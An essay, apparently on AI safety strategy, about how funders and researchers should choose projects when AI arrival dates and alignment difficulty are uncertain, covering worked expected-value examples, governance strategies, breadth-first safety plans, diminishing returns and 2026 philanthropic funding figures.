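Ladish says he isn't recommending that people bet everything on one unlikely scheme. He says those who don't know of any outs should look for some, for instance by searching for new alignment strategies, finding exceptional researchers or seeking more time through regulation. He also distinguishes comfortable improbabilities from things that must go right for humanity to survive. Any successful plan will probably need several of the latter, so he considers it legitimate to work on one even if the others are unlikely to go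 right.

The test at the start of the section shows why this distinction matters. Suppose survival requires three breakthroughs, each with an independent 30 per cent chance. If a researcher raises the chance of one of them to 40 per cent, the chance of survival rises from 2.7 to 3.6 per cent. In worlds where either of the other two fails, her work is wasted, but so is everyone else's, so she loses nothing by ignoring those worlds. If she instead assumes a comfortable improbability, some other plan could have worked even if the assumption was false, and she has left that plan's advantage out of the right-hand side of the test.

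Several readers doubted that people could tell the difference in practice. One commenter on *Don’t die with dignity; instead play to your outs* pointed out that nobody can list humanity's outs the way *Magic* players can list theirs. Someone who plays to the outs she can think of may ruin others she never noticed. For example, a drastic campaign to delay AI might turn officials against the researchers they would otherwise have listened to.

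Another feared that the slogan would encourage reckless plans, which can do huge damage far more easily than good plans can solve the problem. Ladish replied that people drawn to such plans are usually bad at carrying them out. That is only partly reassuring, because a badly executed plan can still discredit everyone associated with it. Ladish worried more that constant pessimism would stop people from looking for good plans, and he mentioned a leading alignment researcher whose motivation had suffered from it.

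Needing an assumption to be true can also make it seem more probable. *Optimistic Assumptions, Longterm Planning, and Cope* describes an exercise in which three junior alignment researchers had to write a complete plan for solving a level of the puzzle game *Baba Is You* before making a move. Each decided that the level looked impossible unless some doubtful assumption was true, and then gave that assumption a probability of about 70 per cent. They made nine such predictions, and all were wrong. If the probabilities had been right and the predictions independent, the chance of this would have been less than 1 in 30,000.

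Three people playing a deliberately counterintuitive game can't show how often researchers make this mistake in their work. When the author repeated the exercise with a group that included more experienced people, one solved the level at the first attempt and another failed but had given a suitably low probability. Still, the first three researchers did aloud what Yudkowsky warns about. Someone who raises an assumption's probability from 10 to 70 per cent because her plan depends on it makes the left-hand side of the test seven times too large.

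A recent argument about outs avoids this by keeping the small probability in the calculation. *FAQ*, a post from August 2026, defends work on reprogenetics, the genetic engineering of future children, as a way to produce people intelligent enough to solve AI risk. The children would take decades to grow up, and the author accepts that the work is almost useless if AGI arrives within 15 years.

Suppose AGI has a 10 per cent chance of arriving in each year that it hasn't yet arrived. It then has a 1.5 per cent chance of taking more than 40 years, and a 0.5 per cent chance of taking more than 50. Work that made the world safe in year 40 instead of year 50 would therefore reduce the risk by about one percentage point. With a yearly chance of 5 per cent, the reduction would be about five points.

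One percentage point would be a lot for a small field. But the calculation assumes that the new generation would succeed and that today's work could bring that success forward by a decade. Even if both are true, a funder would have to compare the result with what the same money could do in scenarios where AGI comes sooner. The author thinks there are few ways to get a good outcome if AGI comes within five years, and that this should count against focusing on those years.

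### Hard and easy alignment

Yudkowsky's opponents on this question often said that researchers should act as if alignment is easy, because everyone is doomed if it is hard. An alignment researcher writing on LessWrong answered them with a direct comparison. By hard alignment he meant the problem as MIRI has traditionally described it, in which powerful AI systems pursue worthless goals by default and destroy everything people value along the way. Alignment is easy if some part of that picture is wrong. The two quantities to compare are

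p(hard) × value obtainable if alignment is hard

p(easy) × value obtainable if alignment is easy

He thought hard alignment was likely enough, and his plan for it workable enough, to justify carrying on. Suppose he thought hard alignment was 70 per cent likely and his work would add half a percentage point to the chance of survival in that case, while switching to the easy case would add a full point if alignment were easy. Multiplying each gain by its probability gives 0.35 points for the hard case and 0.30 for the easy one. He should keep working on hard alignment, even though he could achieve twice as much if alignment were easy.

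With these invented numbers, he should switch if he comes to think hard alignment is less than two-thirds likely. Some readers thought he should already have done so. One argued that new training methods were making the traditional picture look increasingly false. If that reader is right, p(hard) falls and acting as if alignment is easy may become the better choice, but the reason would be that hard alignment is less likely, rather than that we are doomed if alignment is hard.

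The value obtainable in a scenario should be measured by what a researcher's work would add, which may be small if alignment is easy and companies would solve it anyway. Suppose her work would raise the chance of survival in the easy case only from 98 to 98.2 per cent, but would add 0.5 percentage points in the hard case. Even if hard alignment has only a 30 per cent probability, the expected gain is 0.15 points for the hard case (30 per cent of 0.5) and 0.14 for the easy case (70 per cent of 0.2). A researcher who acts as if alignment is easy is betting on a narrower scenario, in which it is easy enough for her work to help but hard enough that companies would not solve it without her.

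## Actions that pay off, or do harm, in several scenarios

Anyone who bets on one scenario also needs to know what their work would achieve in the others. Suppose the funder choosing between Projects A and B finds a Project C, which costs the same and would improve computer security at AI companies. Project C is worth 3 in Early, 3 in Middle and 2 in Late.

| | Early | Middle | Late | Expected impact |
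|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.3 | |
| Project A | 6 | 1 | 0 | 2.2 |
| Project B | 1 | 3 | 1 | 1.8 |
| Project C | 3 | 3 | 2 | 2.7 |

Project C has the highest expected impact, at 0.3 × 3 + 0.4 × 3 + 0.3 × 2 = 2.7. It never does worse than Project B, so the funder can rule out Project B without estimating any probabilities.

The best available payoffs are now 6, 3 and 2, which give leverage weights of 50 per cent for Early, 33 per cent for Middle and 17 per cent for Late. If she funds the best project for the scenario with the most weight, she still chooses Project A and gives up 0.5.

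Project C's regret is 3 in Early, where Project A does better. Project A's regret is 2 in both Middle and Late. Weighted by probability, Project A gains 0.3 × 3 = 0.9 over Project C in Early and loses 0.7 × 2 = 1.4 in the other two scenarios. Its gain exceeds its loss only if the probability of Early is above 40 per cent. At 40 per cent, Early would have about 61 per cent of the leverage weight, assuming Middle and Late stay in the ratio of 4 to 3. Even a clear majority of the weight may therefore not justify planning for Early alone.

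Project C could be the right choice even if it were not the best project in any scenario. Suppose its impact in Middle is only 2.5, compared with 3 for Project B, and a new project has an impact of 3 in Late and none elsewhere. In each scenario, some other project now does better than Project C, but Project C still has the highest expected impact, at 2.5. A funder who picks one scenario and acts as if it holds will never choose Project C. To find it, she has to compare the projects across all the scenarios.

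### Specialised and broad strategies

Forethought lists strategies that suit particular dates for automation. Shares in today's leading AI companies are worth most if automation comes soon, before a slump or new competitors can reduce their value. Supporting candidates for state or junior national office is more useful if automation comes later, once some of them have risen to more powerful posts. Building an AI safety community in China would also take a long time, and China's attitude is more likely to matter if automation comes late.

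A funder should measure payoffs by their effect on the outcome, not in money. The shares, for example, might make the most money if automation comes by the end of 2027, when money would be hardest to spend well.

*Strategic Visions in AI Governance*, by Delaney, Kostylew and colleagues, compares nine broad views of how the world could get safely through the arrival of powerful AI. Better cybersecurity at AI developers is desirable under almost all of them, but increasing the American lead over China looks less valuable to people who want to preserve an international balance of power.

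In *AI Preparedness*, a Centre for Future Generations report, Janků, Bogerd and colleagues consider five possible futures for Europe, from a plateau in AI progress to AI systems that automate their own improvement. They warn that policymakers who bet heavily on one future may be unprepared for another. They propose twenty policies meant to perform well in all five, and assess each for robustness, urgency, political tractability and difficulty.

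A policy can help in every scenario without helping much in any. A project with an impact of 2 in each of the funder's three scenarios has an expected impact of 2.0, less than Project A's 2.2, even though Project A achieves nothing in Late. Project C has the highest expected impact because it matches the best specialist in Middle and does fairly well in the other two scenarios. If its impact were a fifth lower in every scenario, its expected impact would be 2.16 and Project A would narrowly beat it.

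Clark had a similar doubt about his "no regret" actions, which he thought would almost certainly be insufficient if powerful AI arrived very soon. The funder should still choose them if they would improve the outcome more than the alternatives, which might also be insufficient. His doubt matters more if an early arrival would put the world on the flat bottom of the success curve, where only drastic measures would achieve much.

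### When a project does harm elsewhere

The drastic measures Clark considered could do damage if powerful AI came later than expected. AI companies might find extreme security onerous and abandon it after a while. Compulsory testing could provoke a backlash, and Clark saw an early sign of this in the 2024 debate over SB 1047, a Californian AI safety bill. Public warnings about a particular misuse could damage the credibility of whoever gave them. They could also give someone the idea of trying that misuse, which would be harmful whenever powerful AI arrived.

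A payoff can be negative. Suppose Project A includes a campaign to warn officials that powerful AI is imminent. If Late holds, the officials conclude that the warning was a false alarm and stop listening, which counts as a harm of 2. Project A's expected impact then falls from 2.2 to 1.6, below even Project B's 1.8. For Project A to beat Project C, Early would now have to be about 49 per cent likely instead of 40. The leverage weights don't change, because Project C still has the best payoff in Late. A funder who looked only at the weights would therefore miss the harm.

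A warning can be worth giving even if it will probably prove wrong. If it gains 6 in Early and loses 2 in each of the other two scenarios, it is better than silence whenever Early is more than 25 per cent likely. But someone who follows this rule and warns of several such dangers, each 30 per cent likely, will be wrong about most of them. Officials who judge her by how often the dangers appeared will trust her less, even though every warning was justified.

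In *broad timelines*, Ord thinks people make this problem worse by naming a single year. He expected some of them to lose credibility in 2027, because many media outlets had reported *AI 2027* as a precise prediction when it was meant as an illustration. He wrote this in March 2026, before Lifland and colleagues moved their forecasts earlier, so 2027 may prove less embarrassing than he feared. He would tell a policymaker that transformative AI could come next year or six presidential terms from now. That range would be harder to discredit than a single date, but it might also be less likely to prompt action.

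The harm a false alarm does is hard to estimate. If AI keeps improving visibly, people may forgive a warning that came ten years too early. But if they have spent those ten years using helpful, apparently harmless AI systems, they may find the warning harder to believe.

An action can do harm in other scenarios without damaging anyone's credibility. Someone who expects transformative AI within two years might compromise her values to win over the people who now run AI companies and governments. Ord thinks people should be less willing to make that compromise if they take later dates seriously, since by 2035 others may be in charge.

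### Work that outlasts its scenario

Project A's payoffs of 1 in Middle and 0 in Late are based on the assumption that its value mostly disappears when its plans go out of date. But the people who wrote the plans will have gained experience and could move on to other problems, as Forethought suggests. If their later work adds 1 to Project A's payoff in each of Middle and Late, its payoffs become 6, 2 and 1 and its expected impact rises to 2.9, more than Project C's 2.7. Adding about 0.7 to each would be enough for a tie.

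The funder should therefore ask what the team would do if Early didn't happen. A group of researchers who understand how AI companies work may be useful for decades. But if most of them would return to other careers, the original payoffs are more accurate.

Long projects, by contrast, may not be finished in time to help in an early scenario. In *broad timelines*, Ord considers whether to write another book, which would take about five years to have a real impact. He puts the chance of transformative AI within five years at about one in five, so he would expect the book to keep 80 per cent of its value. He should therefore write it if, ignoring that risk, it would do at least 1.25 times as much good as the best project with an immediate effect. Someone who puts the chance at 60 per cent would need the book to do at least 2.5 times as much good.

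The 80 per cent is a little high, because if transformative AI arrives in the seventh year, the book will have had only two years to influence anyone. Immediate work is also probably more neglected. Even so, Ord guesses that people whose best option takes five to ten years to produce results should stick with it about half the time, because a person's best option is often several times better than their second best.

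### Waiting and switching

The funder might prefer to wait until she knows which scenario holds. If waiting did no harm, she could choose the best project for that scenario, and her expected impact would be 0.3 × 6 + 0.4 × 3 + 0.3 × 2 = 3.6. But suppose the delay halves every project's impact in Early and does no harm in the other scenarios. Her expected impact is then 0.3 × 3 + 0.4 × 3 + 0.3 × 2 = 2.7, no better than funding Project C today.

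She may do better by starting one project and keeping the ability to switch. Suppose she pays in two equal instalments, each buying half of a project's payoff, and learns whether Early holds before paying the second.

| Plan | Early | Middle | Late | Expected impact |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Project A throughout | 6 | 1 | 0 | 2.2 |
| Project C throughout | 3 | 3 | 2 | 2.7 |
| Start with A, switch to C if Early doesn't hold | 6 | 2 | 1 | 2.9 |
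| Start with C, switch to A if Early holds | 4.5 | 3 | 2 | 3.15 |

Both plans that include a switch beat both that don't, and the best plan starts with Project C. But the last row assumes that the second half of Project A works just as well without the first half, and in Early there may be too little time for a late start to achieve as much. If a late start on Project A would achieve only 1.5 instead of 3, the funder gains nothing by switching to it, because the second half of Project C also achieves 1.5 in Early. The last plan is then worth 2.7, and she should start with Project A.

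So Project A can be the better first step if Project C can be delayed, even though Project C is better for a funder who must commit to one project. In the example, starting with Project A is no longer the better plan if the delay makes Project C lose more than about 22 per cent of what its second instalment would have achieved.

The two plans that switch projects also depend on different information. A funder who starts with Project C has to recognise Early in time to act, while one who starts with Project A only has to notice that Early hasn't happened. In *broad timelines*, Ord warns that uncertainty about dates probably won't be resolved until the events are upon us, when only crude responses will be possible. METR's study of Anthropic suggests that some evidence may arrive sooner, but a funder who reads it in late 2026 has little time to start a new project for 2027.

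Society as a whole can prepare for both early and late arrival of transformative AI. In an August 2026 interview with Wiblin, Ord gave 2038 as his median for transformative AI but said he couldn't rule it out within nine months. He wanted governments to hedge against an early arrival while building institutions, treaties and technical methods that might take many years.

### Strategies that are hard to reverse

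*Analysis of Global AI Governance Strategies* (Martin, Bullock and Katzke, 2024) compares three strategies for governments. Under Cooperative Development, national and international rules help trustworthy developers keep a lead, which they use to build defences against dangerous AI. Under Strategic Advantage, the United States or a group of allies nationalises or nearly nationalises its AI companies and races to develop aligned AI first. A Global Moratorium slows or pauses development above a certain capability level to allow more time for safety work.

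Their ranking of the strategies depends on how long transformative AI will take and how hard alignment is. Strategic Advantage does well if alignment is easy and transformative AI is less than five years away. They favour a moratorium if alignment is very hard, unless transformative AI is a long way off. If it is more than about twenty years away, they favour Cooperative Development.

Each ranking gives the best strategy for someone who knows the date and the difficulty. A reader objected that even a modest chance of hard alignment should favour a moratorium, because misaligned AI would be much worse than a delay. A co-author replied that the rankings were conditional, and agreed that a moratorium would probably do better in a model that included the uncertainty. He also warned that a half-successful moratorium could be the worst outcome if alignment is feasible, because careful developers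 might lose their lead to reckless ones.

An invented example shows how both could be right. Suppose transformative AI is close and there is a 70 per cent chance that alignment is easy. Strategic Advantage leads to a future worth 100 if alignment is easy and nothing if it is hard. A successful moratorium leads to 90 if alignment is easy, because the benefits come later, and 50 if it is hard. Strategic Advantage is better in the more likely case, but its average is 70 and the moratorium's is 78. Suppose also that a half-successful moratorium leads to 60 if alignment is easy and nothing if it is hard. If an attempted moratorium has more than about a 22 per cent chance of ending that way, Strategic Advantage has the higher average.

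The strategies also differ in how easily a government could change course. Martin and colleagues think a government could move from Cooperative Development to either of the other two strategies. Leaving Strategic Advantage would be much harder, because the race would have damaged the trust that cooperation requires. A government could probably move from a moratorium to Cooperative Development, but if chips had kept improving in the meantime, AI might advance very suddenly once the restrictions ended.

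This flexibility is one reason they treat Cooperative Development as the default when it can work. Strategic Advantage can do lasting harm if transformative AI is far away, since a government that adopts it too soon speeds up AI development and worsens international rivalry without gaining its lead any sooner. But they rule out Cooperative Development if time is very short, because countries and companies would have too much reason to race. Flexibility would also be worth little then, since a government would have no time to switch strategies.

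Governments could reduce the harm from misjudging AI progress by agreeing on a moratorium in advance and starting it only if AI systems pass a specified danger point, such as fully automating AI research. If progress stalled, the restrictions would never take effect. In a scenario where dangerous AI arrives early, the arrangement would still fail if tests didn't detect that AI had passed the danger point, or if governments spent months arguing about whether it had.

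### Breadth-first plans

AI companies' own safety plans can also depend on a particular future. *We Need Breadth-First AI Safety Plans* (Dickens, 2026) lists eight conditions that must all hold for Google's April 2025 plan to succeed. For example, AI capabilities must not jump unexpectedly, someone must be able to tell which capabilities are dangerous, and Google must devote enough computing power to alignment research even when other uses would be more profitable. If each condition independently had a 90 per cent chance of holding, there would be only a 43 per cent chance that all eight held.

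Dickens calls this a depth-first plan, because each step relies on the ones before it. He wants companies to add breadth through measures that would still work if the main plan's assumptions were false. Google already does some of this by trying both to stop its models from acquiring harmful aims and to limit the damage they could do if they acquired them anyway.

If three conditions each have an independent 50 per cent chance of holding, a plan that needs all of them has a 12.5 per cent chance of success. With three separate measures that each depend on a different condition, the chance that at least one works is 87.5 per cent. This advantage shrinks if the conditions tend to fail together. For example, a company that drops one precaution under pressure from competitors will probably drop others too.

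Breadth also takes staff and money. Suppose a company could give one measure a 50 per cent chance of working by assigning all its safety researchers to it, or a 15 per cent chance by assigning a third of them. If it divided them equally among three independent measures, the chance that at least one worked would be about 39 per cent, so it would do better to concentrate on one. Dickens thinks breadth matters most for the main possibilities, such as different speeds of takeoff, and that further branching quickly becomes complicated.

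He considers a report by Peter Barnett and Aaron Scher the broadest plan published so far. It covers four scenarios, and he thinks the strategy they favour, "Off Switch and Halt", depends on the fewest conditions. But he acknowledges that the number of conditions is only a rough guide to a plan's chances. If a halt to AI development depended on one condition with a 10 per cent chance of holding, it would be less likely to succeed than a plan with eight conditions at 90 per cent each.

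## Diminishing returns when money gathers on one scenario

A company with few safety researchers may do best to put them all on one measure, but a funder with hundreds of millions of dollars will run out of the best projects for any one scenario before she runs out of money.

Suppose funders have already spent $100 million each on work that helps in Early and work that helps in Middle. Project A's payoff of 6 in Early is what one more grant would achieve now. Once Project A is funded, the next grant for Early has to go to a slightly worse project, and after a few dozen grants the best remaining project might have a payoff of 4. On a graph of results against total spending, influence is the slope at the current level of spending, and it usually falls as spending rises. The leverage weights describe the next grant, so they can mislead a funder who is about to make a hundred grants.

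### Dividing a large budget

She can begin with the scenario where probability times payoff is highest. As she funds projects there, the product falls, and when it reaches the level of the second-best scenario she starts to fund both. By the time she has spent everything,

probability × marginal return = the same number in every scenario she has funded

where the marginal return is what the last dollar adds if that scenario holds. If the products were unequal, she could do more good by moving a dollar from the scenario with the lower product to the one with the higher. In any scenario she hasn't funded, even the first dollar would have a lower product. When projects help in several scenarios, she can apply the same rule to projects instead, adding up each one's products over all the scenarios.

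To use the rule, she has to know how fast the marginal return falls. People often assume that returns are logarithmic, so each doubling of total spending adds the same benefit. The marginal return then halves whenever total spending doubles.

For simplicity, suppose that money for Early helps only in Early, and money for Middle only in Middle. Early's product starts at 0.3 × 6 = 1.8 and Middle's at 0.4 × 3 = 1.2. Another $50 million for Early brings total spending there to $150 million and lowers the payoff from 6 to 4. Early's product is then 0.3 × 4 = 1.2, the same as Middle's. From then on, the funder keeps the two products equal by splitting each further dollar 60 to 40 between Early and Middle.

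| New money | To Early | To Middle | Early's share | Impact lost by giving it all to Early |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $50 million | $50 million | $0 | 100% | 0% |
| $100 million | $80 million | $20 million | 80% | 2% |
| $400 million | $260 million | $140 million | 65% | 14% |
| $800 million | $500 million | $300 million | 62.5% | 19% |

Acting as if Early holds is almost harmless with $100 million but wastes nearly a fifth of the possible impact with $800 million. As the budget grows, the split between Early and Middle approaches 60 to 40.

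Late starts with a product of only 0.3. If it has also already received $100 million, it gets nothing until the new budget passes $800 million, when the products for Early and Middle have also fallen to 0.3. As the budget grows further, the shares going to Early, Middle and Late approach 55, 36 and 9 per cent, the leverage weights for Projects A and B. The shares approach those weights only because past spending is the same in all three scenarios. If Early had already received $200 million and the next grant there still had a payoff of 6, its returns would fall more slowly, and the split between Early and Middle would approach 75 to 25.

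Someone with $1 million to give should put all of it into Early, because $1 million barely changes the slope. The same is true of anyone with less than $50 million, as long as other donors don't change their plans in response. So a small donor who gives nothing to Middle and a foundation that gives it $140 million may agree on every probability and every payoff.

### Why returns might be logarithmic

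One argument starts from Cotton-Barratt's (2014) analysis of a single problem in *Estimating cost-effectiveness for problems of unknown difficulty*. Suppose a problem might cost anything from $1 million to $1 billion to solve, and the true cost is equally likely to lie in each doubling of that range. There are about ten doublings, so each doubling of spending adds about 10 percentage points to the chance of success. Going from $1 million to $2 million adds as much as going from $500 million to $1 billion.

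In *Part 4* of a series on setting research priorities, Cotton-Barratt (2015) extended this to whole fields and called it a "law of logarithmic returns". He assumed that a field contains many separate problems whose difficulty varies enormously, and that harder problems are no more valuable to solve than easier ones. Suppose ten problems cost about $1 million each, ten cost about $2 million each, ten cost about $4 million each, and so on. If researchers take the easiest first, each batch brings the same benefit as the one before but costs twice as much.

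Researchers rarely know in advance which problems are easiest, so Cotton-Barratt also considered people who know every cost and benefit, and people who know nothing and work on all the problems at once. Returns were roughly logarithmic in both cases, though less closely in the second. In a simple model with 100 problems, each 5 per cent harder than the last, doubling total spending from 1,000 to 2,000 units cut the marginal return by a factor of 1.4, instead of the 2 expected from logarithmic returns. With 200 problems the factor was 1.9. He doubts the difference matters much in practice, because it comes from running out of problems, and new questions tend to arise as real fields grow.

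If returns are logarithmic, a field whose resources grow exponentially should make progress at a steady rate. Cotton-Barratt cites the philosopher Nicholas Rescher, who found in 1978 that first-rate scientific discoveries had come at a steady rate while resources grew exponentially. American approvals of new drugs show the same pattern. This pattern fits logarithmic returns but doesn't prove them, since stricter regulation, for example, could also make each new drug more expensive.

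### When returns follow another curve

Cotton-Barratt expects the logarithmic law to fail at the beginning and end of a field, and work to prevent AI takeover is still young. He mentions research by Roland Wagner-Döbler, who found that the number of first-rate contributors grew with the logarithm of the total number of contributors in mature fields, but with its square root in new ones. Cotton-Barratt notes that counting good researchers is a rough way to measure progress. But if progress in AI safety grows with the square root of spending, the marginal return falls by only 29 per cent when spending doubles.

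According to *Pareto-distributed opportunities imply isoelastic utility*, Coefficient Giving, then called Open Philanthropy, has described returns to grantmaking as "logarithmic by default". But in 2021 it modelled the marginal returns of GiveWell, which recommends global health charities, as inversely proportional to spending raised to the power 0.375, so each doubling of spending reduces them by about 23 per cent. Returns diminish more slowly in this model than on a logarithmic curve, where the power is 1, or a square-root curve, where it is 0.5.

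| Curve | New money before Early loses its edge | Split of a new $400 million | Split of a very large budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logarithmic | $50 million | 65 to 35 | 60 to 40 |
| Square root | $125 million | 79 to 21 | 69 to 31 |
| Power of 0.375 | $195 million | 87 to 13 | 75 to 25 |

On either of the gentler curves, a funder with $100 million should give it all to Early. But global health is a poor guide to AI safety. A charity that distributes mosquito nets can usually move on to another district, whereas a second team with the same plan for AI companies may add very little.

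Some projects achieve nothing below a minimum size. The argument from unknown difficulty holds only if a small budget has some chance of being enough. If everyone knows that a problem will cost billions, raising its budget from $1 million to $2 million is useless unless the increase attracts much more money later. Suppose Early and Middle each need a research institute that can't open with less than $90 million. A funder who gives $80 million to Early and $20 million to Middle can't open either institute. She should compare the value of a whole institute for each scenario, instead of the value of the last dollar spent on each, and open the one for Early.

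Returns can also increase for a while. Resolution, a new organisation for alignment research, says it needs a critical mass of excellent researchers who work closely together across related areas. If it is right, the fiftieth researcher may add more than the tenth. Suppose the benefit in each scenario grows with the square of the new money spent there, weighted 1.8 for Early and 1.2 for Middle. A funder following the equal-returns rule would then give 40 per cent to Early and 60 per cent to Middle. This is the worst possible split, achieving only 40 per cent of the benefit of giving everything to Early. She should instead concentrate her money on one scenario until returns there begin to diminish, and only then divide it.

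The law also assumes that no single discovery is worth far more than the rest. If one breakthrough would solve most of the alignment problem, the actual benefit would jump once funding reached the level needed to produce it. As long as nobody knows what that level is, the logarithmic curve may still describe the expected benefit, but past progress would be little help in predicting what the next dollar will achieve.

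### How much money there is

Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026) is a regularly updated list of the main philanthropic funders of AI safety, compiled by a charitable grants platform. In November it gave these estimates, in millions of dollars:

| Funder | Given in 2025 | Expected in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | 409 | 1,000 |
| OpenAI Foundation | 0 | 250 |
| Longview Philanthropy | 60 | 200 |
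| Macroscopic | 30 | 100 |
| Astralis Foundation | no figure | 100 |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | 35 | 64 |
| Seven smaller funders | 32 | 138 |
| Total | about 570 | about 1,850 |

If these estimates are right, giving has more than tripled in a year. Many of the estimates are best guesses, and some money is counted twice because one funder pays another. Longview has also removed its $200 million target from its website. The table excludes government spending and AI companies' spending on their own safety research.

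Coefficient Giving accounts for more than half of the 2026 total. Its *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity*, published in September, reports commitments of $168 million in 2024 and $351 million in 2025 to technical AI safety, security and building up the field. The organization was on track to commit more than $1 billion in 2026, and committed $352 million in August alone.

The OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls OpenAI, has far more money but has only begun to spend it. TMTPost's *OpenAI非营利基金会资产达1670亿美元*, a Chinese news report from December, puts its assets at the end of 2025 at about $167 billion, mostly in OpenAI shares. The foundation gave away about $41 million in 2025. In the eight months before the report, it approved $1 billion in grants and paid out several hundred million. Much of this money is for other causes. WTOP News' *OpenAI Foundation pledges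 $1B in grants* (2026) reports that when the foundation pledged to grant $1 billion within a year, its plans included health research and the effects of AI on jobs and children's mental health. In June the foundation said it was finalising more than $130 million in grants for "AI resilience", which includes the safety of AI models and protection against biological and computer attacks. By November, Manifund still could not find a list of the recipients.

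Donations from Anthropic's founders and staff could be larger than either funder's present giving, but nobody knows when they will come. In *Coefficient Giving's CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom*, Smith (2026) reports an estimate by Nan Ransohoff of the payments company Stripe that Anthropic and OpenAI's planned stock market listings could create about $370 billion in philanthropic assets. According to TNW, this figure combines the OpenAI Foundation with Anthropic's founders and employees, and giving away a tenth of it each year would come to about $37 billion.

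That sum would be for all causes, but if 5 per cent of it went to AI safety, that portion would roughly match Manifund's total for 2026. Alexander Berger, who runs Coefficient Giving, told Smith that he had basically no idea how much would come to his organisation, because Anthropic's donors are separate individuals. The assets are also mostly shares in AI companies, so a fall in their value would shrink the gifts.

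Nobody seems to have published an estimate of how much of this money is aimed at early scenarios. Manifund sorts it by funder. Coefficient Giving has had a team since 2025 that plans for transformative AI arriving within the next few years, but it hasn't said how much the team spends. Its other AI teams work by theme and hedge across possible arrival dates. Coefficient Giving also thinks most of its work is worth doing even if transformative AI takes a long time, so assigning each grant to a single scenario would be misleading. A better survey would ask grantmakers what share of each grant's expected benefit depends on AI systems taking over AI research before, say, 2029.

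A funder can still use the equal-returns rule without such a survey. She can look for the best unfunded project for each scenario, estimate what it would achieve if that scenario happened, and multiply by the scenario's probability. If the result is higher for Early than for Middle, the next grant should go to Early, whatever other funders have spent so far.

### How much early scenarios can absorb

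Forethought doubts that anyone could usefully spend tens of billions of dollars before automation in 2027. If this is right, the marginal return on money in the Early scenario falls much faster than the logarithmic curve implies.

Funders already describe a shortage of grantmakers. A recruitment post by a member of Coefficient Giving's staff, *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, says that dozens of philanthropists hope to deploy tens of billions of dollars in grants and investments over the next several years. Most of this money is held up because very few people can find and check projects. A new grantmaker would probably direct more than $30 million in the first year, and perhaps more than $100 million. Without that person, the money usually stays in an account for another year.

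There are also too few founders. Coefficient Giving's *Help us find founders for new AI safety projects* suggests that most activities that would improve the outcome have no significant project behind them, mainly because funders don't receive promising applications.

A commenter on the recruitment post, who sometimes works as a temporary grantmaker for the Survival and Flourishing Fund, was puzzled because he could immediately name five organisations, including METR, that could each make good use of another $10 million. The post's author replied that Coefficient Giving might not have had time to look at an organisation's latest plans, or the organisation might be looking for other donors. The author also said that some groups could do good with more money, but less than the same money would do elsewhere. That last reason would be an example of diminishing returns. In any case, the five grants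 would total $50 million, a tiny part of tens of billions.

The large grants of 2026 are stronger evidence that money can move quickly. Resolution's *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving* says that six weeks passed between the first conversation and the confirmed grant. Coefficient Giving approved $10 million for a new institute for mathematicians 12 days after first discussing it. The Survival and Flourishing Fund expected to distribute $14 million to $28 million in its main round but recommended about $63 million.

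However, committed money hasn't necessarily paid for useful work yet. Resolution will get $52 million of its grant only if it hires enough people and needs enough computing power. Epoch AI, which tracks AI progress, received $68 million over three years, so if AI research is automated in 2027, much of that money will still be unspent. Small grants go out quickly but don't add up to much. By November, the training organisation BlueDot Impact had made 1,276 grants, worth about $9 million altogether. Even if Coefficient Giving kept up its August pace until the end of 2027, it would commit less than $6 billion more. So the evidence suggests that early scenarios can absorb several billion dollars, at least in commitments, but Forethought's doubt about tens of billions still looks reasonable.

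Computing power is the most likely way to exceed that limit. Resolution plans to spend part of its grant on AI systems that help with mathematical proofs, and Coefficient Giving encourages its grantees to ask for larger computing budgets. A team could double its spending on computing in a week, while doubling its staff might take a year. But people still have to choose the questions and check the answers, so more computing power would also bring diminishing returns unless AI systems could do both reliably. Coefficient Giving also encourages higher salaries, which may attract people who would otherwise work elsewhere. When the higher salaries go to people who would have done the work anyway, the same research costs more.

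If there are only enough teams to use $30 million of the funder's $100 million on Early, she should give the other $70 million to Middle, instead of the $20 million she would give based on the logarithmic curve alone. Early's product would then be about 1.4 and Middle's about 0.7, so an extra million would do twice as much good in Early as in Middle, if someone found a way to use it. A funder who believes in early automation might therefore get more from hiring a grantmaker, or persuading a researcher to found an organisation, than from adding to a grant.

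That kind of preparation takes time. *EA Funds is launching the Transformative AI Fund*, an August 2026 post about a fund for early-stage projects, notes that organisations can receive large grants only if someone gave them small ones first. Coefficient Giving likewise expects money to be worth more to organisations now than in two years, because they need time to hire and plan. If automation comes in the early 2030s, today's small grants could determine how much of the new money anyone can spend well.

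## What others would have done anyway

A grant can also achieve less than it seems to if some of the work it pays for would have happened anyway. Suppose a funder hires ten AI safety researchers, and another donor would have hired four of them for the same work. The funder has added only six researchers to the field. Diminishing returns are a separate effect, because they would change how much the added researchers achieve even if there were no other donor.

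The share of an effort that others would have supplied anyway is its replaceability, r. For an effort e,

addition to total effort = e × (1 − r)

In the example, r is 0.4. But the other donor still has the money for four salaries and may do something useful with it. Sempere (2019), in *Shapley values*, describes a malaria charity that spends $1 million on bed nets. Without it, a government department would have spent $500,000 on the same nets, but now spends that money on something half as valuable. The charity has therefore added the equivalent of $750,000 of nets: its own $1 million, minus the $500,000 it displaced, plus $250,000 for what the department did instead. If v is the value of the others' alternative as a fraction of the value of the original work,

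addition in value = e × (1 − r + r × v)

If v is 1, replaceability costs nothing. The simpler formula is right when the others have nothing useful to turn to.

An effort can also attract money, which makes r negative. In another of Sempere's examples, the charity's $1 million leads a foundation to add $400,000 that it would otherwise have spent on something half as good. The charity has then added the equivalent of $1.2 million.

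### Jobs, grants and computing power

The usual example in careers advice is a surgeon who performs 100 life-saving operations. If she had chosen another career, someone else would probably have taken the job and saved many of the same patients. 80,000 Hours apologised in *‘Replaceability’ isn’t as important as you might think (or we’ve suggested)* (2015) for sometimes presenting this argument too simply. It had suggested that a person's direct impact in a job is typically near zero, and it feared this had discouraged people from joining high-impact organisations, including 80,000 Hours itself.

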